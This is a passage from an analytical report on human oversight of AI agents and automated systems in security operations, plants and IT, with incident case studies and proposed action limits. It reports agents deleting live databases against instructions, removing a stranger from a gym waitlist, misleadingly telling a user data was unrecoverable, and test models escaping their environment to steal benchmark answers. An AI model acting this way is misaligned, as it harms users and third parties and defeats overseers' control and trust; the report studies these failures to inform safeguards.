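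In this report's terms, experienced users were moving from in the loop to on the loop. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but an interruption does not always mean someone has spotted a danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases), and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it.

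Anthropic also sampled almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where actions are probably hardest to judge. A Claude model classified the actions, and it had no access to any review that customers carried out elsewhere in their systems.

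The evidence above doesn't show how carefully people read a request before approving it, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. Users approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Careful reviewers might also approve 97% of requests if that many were harmless, and people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a risk. Still, the contrast suggests that users give plans more thought than single commands.

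To test how well human approval stops dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know that the study was about their approval decisions, and the command never ran. Anthropic also had the same commands judged by an automatic classifier, a model it built to block harmful actions.

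| Who blocked the dangerous command | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both the tester and the classifier | 137 | 13.0% |
| Only the classifier | 800 | 76.0% |
| Only the tester | 6 | 0.6% |
| Neither | 110 | 10.4% |

Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues warned of, measured on a large sample. A common proposal is to have a person review the commands that an automatic check lets through. Here, that would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught six of the 116 that the classifier missed.

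The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. People protecting their employer's servers would presumably do better, but how much better cannot be estimated from this study. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had chosen their own mode, possibly for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic published all these results to justify making the classifier the default, so independent replication would be valuable.

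Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is reasonable if these reviews are rare and people treat them more like plans than like one of many routine prompts. The university analysts, who spent several minutes on each ticket and had to put their names to the result, deleted the Companion's recommendation in 31% of cases. Claude Code users rejected 3% of individual actions. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but both sets of data suggest that people exercise more judgement over a few substantial decisions than over a stream of small ones.

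### How fast intruders move and teams respond

Whether a SOC can wait several minutes for human judgement depends on how far an intruder gets in that time. Most published figures on this come from companies that sell faster responses. CrowdStrike sells security software, and ReliaQuest sells an AI platform for security operations. Mandiant, part of Google Cloud, investigates breaches for clients.

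Breakout time is the time an intruder takes to move from one machine to another after reaching the first. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. ReliaQuest (2026) reported an average of 34 minutes and a fastest time of four minutes. The two companies have different customers, so their similar averages partly corroborate each other. CrowdStrike's 2018 report gave an average of 1 hour and 58 minutes, according to *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026).

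Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that, in Mandiant's data, the median time to this hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It also gives a median of 14 days for dwell time, the interval between a break-in and its discovery.

| Interval | Result | Source |
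|---|---|---|
| First machine to second machine, average | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| First machine to second machine, average | 34 minutes | ReliaQuest |
| Break-in to hand-over between criminal groups, median | 22 seconds | Kutscher |
| Break-in to discovery, median | 14 days | Kutscher |
| Containment with AI and automation | 4 minutes | ReliaQuest |
| Containment by hand | Up to 16 hours | ReliaQuest |

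The gap between 29 minutes and 14 days affects how much a delay for human approval matters. If the SOC notices an intruder at once, a manager who takes ten minutes to approve containment may act too late. If the intruder has already been in the network for two weeks, those ten minutes hardly matter, and better detection would help far more. Mandiant's clients first learned of the intrusion from their own staff or systems in only 52% of cases. Mandiant's figures also include espionage, with a median dwell time of 122 days, and presumably under-represent intrusions that a company's own SOC stopped early.

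Kutscher explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original infection, so the second group can start work as soon as it connects. The damage may take longer than the 22-second figure suggests, but a routine malware alert no longer gives a team hours to respond, and Kutscher advises teams to treat such alerts as urgent. A SOC that follows this advice will have more urgent alerts for the same number of analysts to handle.

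ReliaQuest's comparison of four minutes with 16 hours needs more caution. In its press release, the company describes the 16 hours as a maximum in one place and an average in another. Teams may also automate the simple cases and leave the difficult ones to people, which would make manual work look slower than it is. Most importantly, the release does not include how many healthy machines the automation isolated.

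The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer organisation, published its response times after an attack in September 2026. It detected the intrusion in 19 minutes, Columbus reports. It then took 19 hours to mount a first response, including the time to develop a containment plan, and another nine hours to contain the attack. Detection took about 1% of the total time. DIVD's responders had to assemble in person, so a company with a round-the-clock SOC should do much better. But most of the delay came after the alert, when people had to meet, agree on a plan and carry it out, and faster detection would not have shortened that part.

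DIVD says AI agents ran most of that attack, but such cases appear to be recent. Kutscher did not think 2025 was the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. The average breakout times in the table therefore mostly reflect human attackers with good tools.

By October 2026, CrowdStrike had already recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of the year as in the first. Adam Meyers, who leads its work on attackers, told Columbus that agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, or one every 2.4 seconds, while people issue dozens. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports a warning that AI has cut the time attackers need after a break-in to minutes. However, agents do not succeed as quickly as they issue commands. After security controls blocked an agent at an Argentine healthcare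 organisation, it changed tactics within 29 seconds but needed another 17 minutes to obtain protected copies of five passwords.

CrowdStrike used to recommend detecting an intrusion within one minute, investigating it within ten and removing it within 60. Sixty minutes is twice the average breakout time, and Meyers now calls the rule "kind of dead". Yet most responses still depend on people. *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* (Woollacott, 2026) adds that security teams spend most of their time on triage and gathering data by hand, the work that the university's Companion took over.

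### Learned control in working plants

There is much less public data on how people supervise AI in plants than in security teams. The best-known plant deployments began before 2025, and their owners reported energy savings in more detail than how operators behaved.

Google first used a machine-learning model to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. In 2018 the company announced that the system was controlling the equipment directly. Every five minutes the model read data from thousands of sensors and chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy within safety limits. The data centre's own control system checked each instruction against its limits before carrying it out. Operators could switch from AI control to ordinary rules at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

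In early 2022, the Japanese control-systems company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR let a reinforcement-learning system run a distillation column for 35 days. The column separates liquids by boiling point, and experienced staff had previously adjusted its valves by hand because conventional controllers could not manage the process. ENEOS Materials, which later took over the plant, adopted the system for regular use in 2023 after about a year of operation. The companies reported that the system used 40% less steam than manual control.

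Both systems make repeated adjustments to a few settings, with a clear target and firm limits, and both left conventional controls in place. Under these conditions, testing before use can replace approval of every action. The companies' announcements show that learned control can run steadily, but they omit how often and why operators took back control, so they do not establish how well people supervise it. Operators who never intervened might have been watching a reliable system closely or might have stopped watching.

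There is even less evidence for power grids, since the agencies' December 2025 guidance mentions load balancing only as an example and gives no results.

Newer claims about AI agents in industry mostly concern plans. MIT Technology Review Insights' *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026) is a sponsored article produced with AVEVA, which sells industrial software. It cites a 2026 Manufacturing Leadership Council survey in which 66% of manufacturers said they were using or planned to use agentic AI in their operations. This figure does not separate current users from those with only plans. In the same survey, 40% expected some degree of factory autonomy by 2030.

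Rob McGreevy, AVEVA's chief product officer, is cautious for a vendor. He expects AI in plants to remain mostly advisory for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only in narrow, highly repetitive tasks, and says much more testing and validation is necessary. The article also describes operators spending less time approving routine actions and more time defining acceptable limits. Experienced Claude Code users had already partly made this change, but mistakes in a plant can be harder to reverse than mistakes in programming, because a batch of chemicals cannot always be restored the way a file usually can.

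### What organisations say about their control of agents

Surveys ask managers about agents across a whole company, but their questions can be interpreted in many ways. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA. Acting out of scope could mean reading one folder too many or deleting a database, so the 65% figure is a poor measure of harm. It does suggest that companies commonly see agents behave unexpectedly.

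Many organisations would struggle to investigate an incident caused by an AI agent. The security company Arkose Labs surveyed 300 enterprise leaders in February 2026. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports that only 26% were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident. This figure excludes any who were only fairly confident. In the same survey, 97% expected a material security or fraud incident driven by AI agents within 12 months. Arkose sells protection against bots and fraud, so this finding helps it market its products.

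Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, and 49% can audit every action an agent takes. If both figures describe the same organisations, at least 21% let agents act without sign-off and cannot audit everything they do. However, the 70% figure does not separate agents that file tickets from agents that disconnect servers.

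For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about AI in software engineering. The participants came from fields including telecommunications, defence, banking and energy. The researchers found many of them through their own professional networks, so the results do not show how common any practice is. One participant described AI as "a genius junior engineer" whose work needed constant validation. Another, from a national ministry, said that 94% of staff used generative AI every day while the relevant policies were still being written.

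Bosch and colleagues concluded that more autonomy is not a sign of a more advanced organisation. They proposed that an organisation can trust AI only as far as its testing, containment, traceable records and other arrangements support the authority it gives the system. Giving the system more authority than these arrangements support creates risk, while giving it less creates needless work. They based this hypothesis on interviews and left testing it to later studies. Zorz's figures on sign-off and auditing suggest that this mismatch may be common.

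Surveys about the ability to stop agents have a similar weakness, because a manager may know that a stop procedure exists without knowing how long it takes. Columbus suggests timing a security team as it shuts down its own agents. A SOC could do this in a drill, and the result would be more informative than a manager's confidence.

The use of Claude Code shows how far behaviour can depart from a stated rule. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, at a time when the default was still for users to approve each action. Some 62% of users had at some point switched the requests off or told the agent not to ask again about commands. Almost half of those who used the command-line version had written standing rules that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. A manager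 at one of these users' companies could have sincerely but wrongly told a survey that a person approved everything the agent did.

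## Incidents in which automated actions outran people

People who have been through an incident with an AI agent sometimes publish a detailed account, including the access the agent actually had and what they could see while it was working, which surveys leave out. But the writers usually have customers or a reputation to protect, and some wrote before they knew how the incident would end.

### Nine seconds to delete a database

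PocketOS makes software that car rental companies and similar businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for the company. PocketOS's founder published an account of the incident the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

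The agent was working in the staging environment, where developers test changes before making them live. It tried to fix a problem with login details by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found the access token it needed in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web addresses, but it could also be used to delete live data. The agent sent a single command, and nine seconds later the company's live database and its backups had been deleted.

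Nobody at PocketOS was asked to approve the deletion, because Railway's programming interface (API) carried out such commands without confirmation. Nobody could have cancelled it either, because Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made on its website but not those made through the API.

The backups disappeared because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

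The deleted data could be recovered. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's side and explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

The two companies disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token gave its holder full access, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the option was not obvious when creating a token. Both could be partly right, because Abdelwahab's narrower tokens limit which projects the holder can reach, whereas Crane wanted limits on which actions the holder can take. A token for PocketOS's live project alone might still have allowed the holder to delete its database.

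Crane also asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and listed the instructions it had broken. The command that Railway received is much better evidence than this "confession", since an agent's stated reasons may not reflect what drove its actions. The agent made the deletion despite written instructions not to take destructive steps unless asked.

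### An hour with several chances to intervene

People had no chance to intervene in the PocketOS case. Two months earlier, the blogger alexeyondata had several chances to intervene and used one of them, as *How I Dropped Our Production Database* recounts.

The blogger runs DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and manages it with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description and records what it has built in a "state file". In February 2026 the blogger asked Claude Code to set up a second website within the same Terraform project. The agent advised keeping the two apart, but the blogger overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

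| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 26 February, 22:00 | Work on the new website begins without the state file, which is on an old computer |
| 23:00 | The agent deletes the live course platform |
| Midnight | The blogger pays AWS for faster support |
| Friday 27 February, 00:30 | AWS confirms that it still has a copy of the database |
| 22:00 | The database is back |

Without the state file, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began building everything again. Human supervision worked at this point, because the blogger noticed a suspiciously long list of new items, asked about it and cancelled the operation.

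The agent then started to remove the duplicates while the blogger fetched the old state file. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one without the blogger noticing, so Terraform's record now described the live course platform. The agent said it would run "terraform destroy" because this would be cleaner than deleting items individually. The blogger found this logical and let it continue. The first sign of trouble was that the course website had stopped working.

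A slower agent would probably not have helped. The blogger had read the announcement and had time to object, but did not know which state file the command would use. The agent's explanation was convincing because it omitted that fact.

The automatic backups were deleted along with the database, as they had been at PocketOS, but AWS restored the platform from a copy that the customer could not see. The recovered main table of course answers had 1,943,200 rows. The blogger accepted the blame, and now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands by hand.

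Agents can also mislead people about whether recovery is possible. In July 2025 an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, Lemkin. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

### A disputed outage at Amazon

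In December 2025, an AWS service that customers use to track their spending went down, and the cause is disputed. The Decoder summarises a Financial Times report in which four people familiar with the matter said the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon rejected this account and blamed the interruption on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The outage affected one service in one of the company's 39 regions, and Amazon said no customers had enquired about it. Employees also told the newspaper that another Amazon AI tool was involved in a second outage, a claim the company called "entirely false". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident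 reports, includes both accounts of the Kiro outage.

The two explanations of the December outage could both be true. A role with too much access may have allowed the agent to delete the environment, and the agent may have chosen to do so. An engineer with the same access could also have deleted it, but might have tried something less drastic first. Amazon's public statement has no timeline, and its full review is internal, so outsiders cannot tell when the engineers could have stopped the tool.

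Amazon did add mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. This makes sense whichever version is right.

### A lost place in a gym queue

The next incident did very little damage, but its one harmful action was harder for the user to undo than a database deletion. An Australian man asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant combined Claude with OpenClaw, a freely available program for running agents. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 30 April 2026, and ABC News reported it on 10 August.

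The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reconstructs an incident from the agent's messages. The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. The user was fourth on the waiting list for another class. The agent removed the first person on the list, which moved the user up to third, and told the user afterwards.

He asked it to put the person back, but it could not. The booking system checked a user's identity before making a reservation or adding a name to a waiting list, but not before cancelling a place. Anyone could therefore remove another person, who would then have to rejoin the queue themselves, at the back. The gym's staff could presumably have corrected the list by hand, but nobody appears to have contacted the person who lost the place.

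The Next Web reports that the cancellation came before the user asked about moving up, whereas Information Age reports that he asked first. The order affects how much he is to blame, but in both versions he found out too late to prevent the cancellation. The agent did not ask his permission before taking away someone else's place, although it later drafted an email telling the software company about the flaw and waited for his approval before sending it.

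The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government agency responsible for cyber security, cited the case in August 2026 as an example of an agent achieving a goal in a way its user did not intend. ASD relied on the ABC's report, so its notice does not independently confirm the story. OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* attributes the story to the user's own blog. The booking company would not discuss security matters with the ABC.

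### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Automation that uses no AI can do far more damage than any of these agents did. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its security software, and they crashed.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains how the update crashed Windows computers. The update was a data file meant to help CrowdStrike's protection software collect information about new attack methods. An automatic checker should have rejected the file but had a bug. When a computer loaded the file, the protection software tried to read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed. AI did not cause the failure, and CrowdStrike describes such files as separate from the AI models in its product.

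CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That is an average of about 109,000 a minute. The affected devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines.

CrowdStrike's staff could have stopped the file before its release, but they trusted the checker, partly because four earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble. Customers had no similar chance, since even choosing to run an older version of the main software did not delay the data files.

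Withdrawing the file protected computers that connected later but did not repair those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

A gradual release would have limited the damage even if the checker had still failed. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of these machines and taken the same 78 minutes to notice the problem, about 85,000 would have crashed. The other 99% would have waited a little over an hour for new protection. The company had designed these updates to respond quickly to new threats, which is a reason to avoid delay, but after the incident it promised to release them in stages.

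### Twenty-four seconds on the Iberian grid

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was much faster, and AI did not cause it either. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the blackout to technical and regulatory factors, including gaps in voltage control.

The panel's presentation, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), gives the final sequence.

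| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The peninsula's grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

Generators disconnected because the voltage was too high. Some had been absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work but strongly affects the voltage. When these disconnected, the voltage rose further, which caused more generators to disconnect.

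Operators had shunt reactors that could have absorbed some of this power, but the reactors had to be switched manually. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. According to Power Magazine, operators had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage was low.

Operators had two hours to act before the final 24 seconds. The first significant voltage changes began at 10:30, and operators responded to later swings in the grid. Their measures calmed the swings but also raised the voltage, although it stayed within the permitted range. According to pv magazine, operators lacked a live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied.

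The automatic defences did not help much because they disconnected customers, which is useful when there is too little generation but does not lower excessive voltage. Many generators also had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid. This complicates the argument that simple devices are safe because engineers can check them in advance. An engineer could have read any one of these settings, but the danger came from many devices reacting to the same voltage within seconds.

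Power was restorable, but slowly. Digital Substation reports that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

### Speed, opacity, permissions and backups

Asking which changes would have prevented or limited the harm helps separate its causes. If PocketOS's agent had taken nine minutes instead of nine seconds, the company would probably still have lost access to its data, because nobody was watching for a deletion. A token that could change only web addresses would have prevented the deletion. Backups stored separately would not have prevented it, but would have spared the rental companies most of the weekend's disruption.

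| Incident | Was speed decisive? | What people could not see | Excessive permissions or reach | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Probably not | That the token could delete live data | Yes | Backups lost with the database; the host had another copy |
| DataTalks.Club | No | That the agent had replaced the state file | Yes, it could delete the live platform | Backups lost with the database; AWS had another copy |
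| Amazon | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, by Amazon's account | Service restored |
| Gym | Probably not | The cancellation, until afterwards | Yes, it could remove strangers | The agent could not restore the place |
| CrowdStrike | Yes | The fault in the file | Yes, every connected machine was within reach | About ten days for most machines |
| Iberian grid | Yes, in the final seconds | The shortage of reactive power control | Not the main problem | 12 to 16 hours |

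Speed was clearly decisive only in the two cases without AI. In the agent cases, better permissions would have helped more than slower actions, and the two database owners recovered everything only because a hosting company had a copy they did not know about. A few cases cannot establish a general pattern, and none of these agents was defending a network against a live attack, where both speed and delay can cause harm. An organisation that blames every such incident on speed may buy a faster monitoring tool when it needs an access token with fewer permissions.

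The table also shows why the word "opacity" needs to be used carefully. A plain message that the state file had changed might have been enough to prevent the DataTalks.Club deletion, while interpreting the millions of numbers inside Claude would not have prevented it.

### The outages of November 2026

A run of outages in November 2026 shows how easily people can blame AI or attackers without evidence. Failures occurred within seven days at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency. The FAA's network fault grounded flights for more than four hours.

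*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies had no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. Microsoft blamed its outage on a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said neither AI nor agents caused it. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

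The NSA's outage may have been indirectly connected with AI. The agency said an internal network went offline during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems failed to restart after staff installed security patches. The patches followed an October alert about flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. In Clayton's account, people hurried to fix the flaws, and the hurry or the patch itself caused the outage. The outage could therefore have happened without an AI system taking a wrong action. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites former security officials who said that pressure to patch quickly can increase the risk of downtime.

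Chance alone can produce a cluster of seven large outages in a week, even though it looks suspicious. Suppose outages of this size happen independently and average two a week, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance of seven or more in any particular week would be about 0.5%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 20%.

Drawing on more than a decade of reporting, the journalist Whittaker (2026) writes in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* that cyberattacks almost never cause big outages. This is a sensible starting assumption, but it does not establish the cause of a particular outage. Later the same month, Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system.

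The organisations also made their statements early and had an interest in the answer. A statement of "no evidence of a link" within days of an outage means that nobody had found one yet. The expert panel on the Iberian blackout took almost 11 months to publish its final report.

### How often such incidents happen

Case reports can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how often it occurs. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to them. More importantly, nobody knows how many times organisations used agents without damage. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if the cases came from a million uses, but about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion.

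Journalists also choose unusual stories. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality series. Dozens of outlets covered the gym incident within a day, although the known harm was one lost place in a queue. An agent that quietly corrupts a company's stock records may never appear in the news, and the company has little reason to publicise it. The Kiro outage became widely known because people familiar with it talked to a newspaper.

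Incident databases can preserve mistakes from early reports. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists "significant data loss" among the consequences, although Railway recovered the data. Counting permanent losses from such entries would therefore overstate them. A count of all agent failures would probably be too low, because many go unreported.

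Dangerous actions that people stop in time are even harder to count. The blogger cancelled Terraform's first operation, but probably nobody would have written about that if a disaster had not followed. Incident reports therefore cannot show what share of dangerous actions people stop.

None of these incidents involved AI in control of industrial equipment. This is only weak evidence that such control is safe, and even a much longer list without an industrial case would not be strong evidence, because plant owners may keep failures confidential. If a learned controller chooses a bad setting, investigators may blame a sensor or an operator unless the plant recorded the controller's inputs and actions. An independent safety system may also shut the process down before anyone is hurt, and the plant may then record an ordinary stoppage.

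The number of plants matters too. Suppose 50 plants use learned controllers for a year and none has a serious incident. The yearly risk at each plant could still be as high as 6%, since that would leave about a 5% chance of seeing no incidents. If only one incident in five became public, a year without public reports from those plants would be compatible with a risk of almost 30%.

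## Limits and reviews for AI decisions in IT

PocketOS's agent deleted a live database with a single command, too quickly for anyone to review it, but someone could have checked weeks earlier whether the agent's access token allowed more than changes to web addresses. When AI systems act too fast for a person to approve each action, organisations can have people decide beforehand what the system may do without approval and check afterwards what it did. Both are compensating practices, measures that wholly or partly make up for the loss of real-time human review.

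### An action envelope for a SOC agent

An action envelope is a set of actions, with bounds, that an accountable person authorises a system to take without asking. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, a 2026 guide for heads of security, similarly advises organisations to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible".

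Suppose a company with 2,000 staff laptops wants an AI agent to contain malware. The head of the SOC signs this envelope, in which all the numbers are illustrative:

| Term | Setting |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Isolate a staff laptop; sign a staff account out everywhere |
| Condition | Two separate detection tools flag the same laptop or account within 15 minutes |
| Excluded systems | Servers, administrators' accounts, network equipment, the SOC's own machines and everything in the plant |
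| Maximum | 10 actions an hour and 30 a day |
| Automatic rollback | Software reconnects a laptop after 60 minutes if a fresh scan finds nothing |
| Expiry | After 30 days, or when the vendor changes the model |
| Requests beyond these limits | The agent asks the duty manager, then a deputy after five minutes |
| No answer after ten minutes | Laptops: up to 20 more isolations, within the daily maximum. Excluded systems: no action, and the agent keeps calling |

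One morning the IT department installs a new remote-support program on 400 laptops, and both detection tools mistake it for malware. The agent isolates ten laptops and asks for permission to continue. The duty manager sees that all ten have the new program and refuses, so the other 390 people keep working. If the program had been a real worm, the ten-laptop limit would have held the agent back while the worm spread. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the manager's answer and on what the agent does if no answer comes.

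The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend in their May 2026 guidance that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. That is sensible for most office tasks, but during an attack doing nothing can also cause harm. The example therefore has two defaults for when nobody answers a request. The agent isolates more machines if they are laptops, where a mistake does little harm, and takes no action if the target is a server.

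The daily maximum limits how many laptops a fault can cut off when nobody is watching. At ten isolations an hour, a fault that began at six in the evening could cut off 140 laptops by eight the next morning. The daily maximum reduces that to 30. The expiry date means someone has to review the list of excluded systems, which probably matters most when the company has bought a new server and nobody has added it.

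Automatic rollback lets an intruder who can hide from the scan regain access to the network after an hour. At night, when the laptop's owner is asleep, it would be safer to keep the laptop isolated until an analyst looks at it.

These limits are useful only if the agent cannot ignore them. PocketOS had given its agent written instructions, which the agent broke. The company in the example should build the limits into the software that isolates laptops, so that an eleventh request within the hour fails whatever the agent's reasons. Also, under the May guidance, designers and operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval.

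Technical barriers can fail too. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice on 24 July after OpenAI tested models on a benchmark of hacking ability. The models escaped the test environment, partly through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, to get the benchmark's solution. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for the test.

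*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, advises organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. The agencies wrote it for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable "super intelligence (SI)" agents, but say it may also apply to those that deploy them.

### When an action can be undone

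Whether an action is reversible depends on when and where the agent takes it. If an agent isolates an accountant's laptop at two in the morning, an analyst can reconnect it before anyone notices. If the agent isolates it at 9:20, ten minutes before the payroll deadline, the analyst can still reconnect it at 9:40, but staff will be paid late.

Some actions are reversible only for a limited time. A security tool can restore a file it has quarantined as long as it keeps a copy. Railway's 48-hour period for undoing deletions would have saved PocketOS's data if it had applied to the agent's command.

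Reversing one action can also destroy something else, so an agent's ability to roll back its changes is a limited safeguard. If a company restores a server from last night's backup, it loses every order customers have placed since then. The Australian Signals Directorate counts data rollback among the destructive changes that need human approval.

Actions that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose a company has two servers that check passwords, and either can do the job alone. If an agent isolates one, an analyst can still log in and easily reconnect it. If the agent isolates both, nobody can log in, including the analyst. An envelope for servers would therefore need to limit combinations of actions as well as single ones.

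The May guidance recommends classifying agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to allow: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and adversarial exposure. Adversarial exposure is easy to overlook in a SOC. If an agent suspends any account with suspicious logins, an attacker can create such logins to lock out the finance department.

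### Six kinds of limit

The envelope combines several practices that organisations can also use separately.

| Practice | Failure it addresses | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent acts outside its task | The task itself may need dangerous permissions |
| Separate identities | Nobody can tell which agent acted, or stop only that one | A thief with an agent's credentials looks like the agent |
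| Graduated autonomy | An unproven agent gets too much power | A good record on easy cases reveals little about rare ones |
| Rate limits | The same mistake repeats many times | A single action may be disastrous |
| Emergency stop | Harmful activity continues | The damage may come before anyone notices |
| Staged rollout | A faulty update reaches every machine | Some faults appear late or only on unusual machines |

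Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. In one of the May guidance's hypothetical scenarios, an organisation lets an agent that installs security updates write almost anywhere in the file system. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying evidence in the logs. Narrower permissions would have blocked the second task without affecting the first.

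A SOC agent is a harder case because its ordinary work is disruptive. An attacker who takes over an agent that isolates machines can use it to isolate the defenders. The example envelope addresses this risk by excluding the SOC's own machines. The agencies also recommend issuing credentials for one privileged action and then withdrawing them, so that a thief has little time to use them. They advise checking permission at every request, because an agent that checked only at start-up could keep using an authorisation that no longer applies.

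Separate identities help most during an incident. If five agents share one account and one of them misbehaves, the SOC has to close the account and stop all five, possibly in the middle of an attack. With separate accounts, it can stop only the agent that is misbehaving. Sample text in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) would have organisations give AI defence agents unique and traceable identities. Separate identities do not help if an attacker steals an agent's keys. The May guidance warns that the logs may then look legitimate and delay detection.

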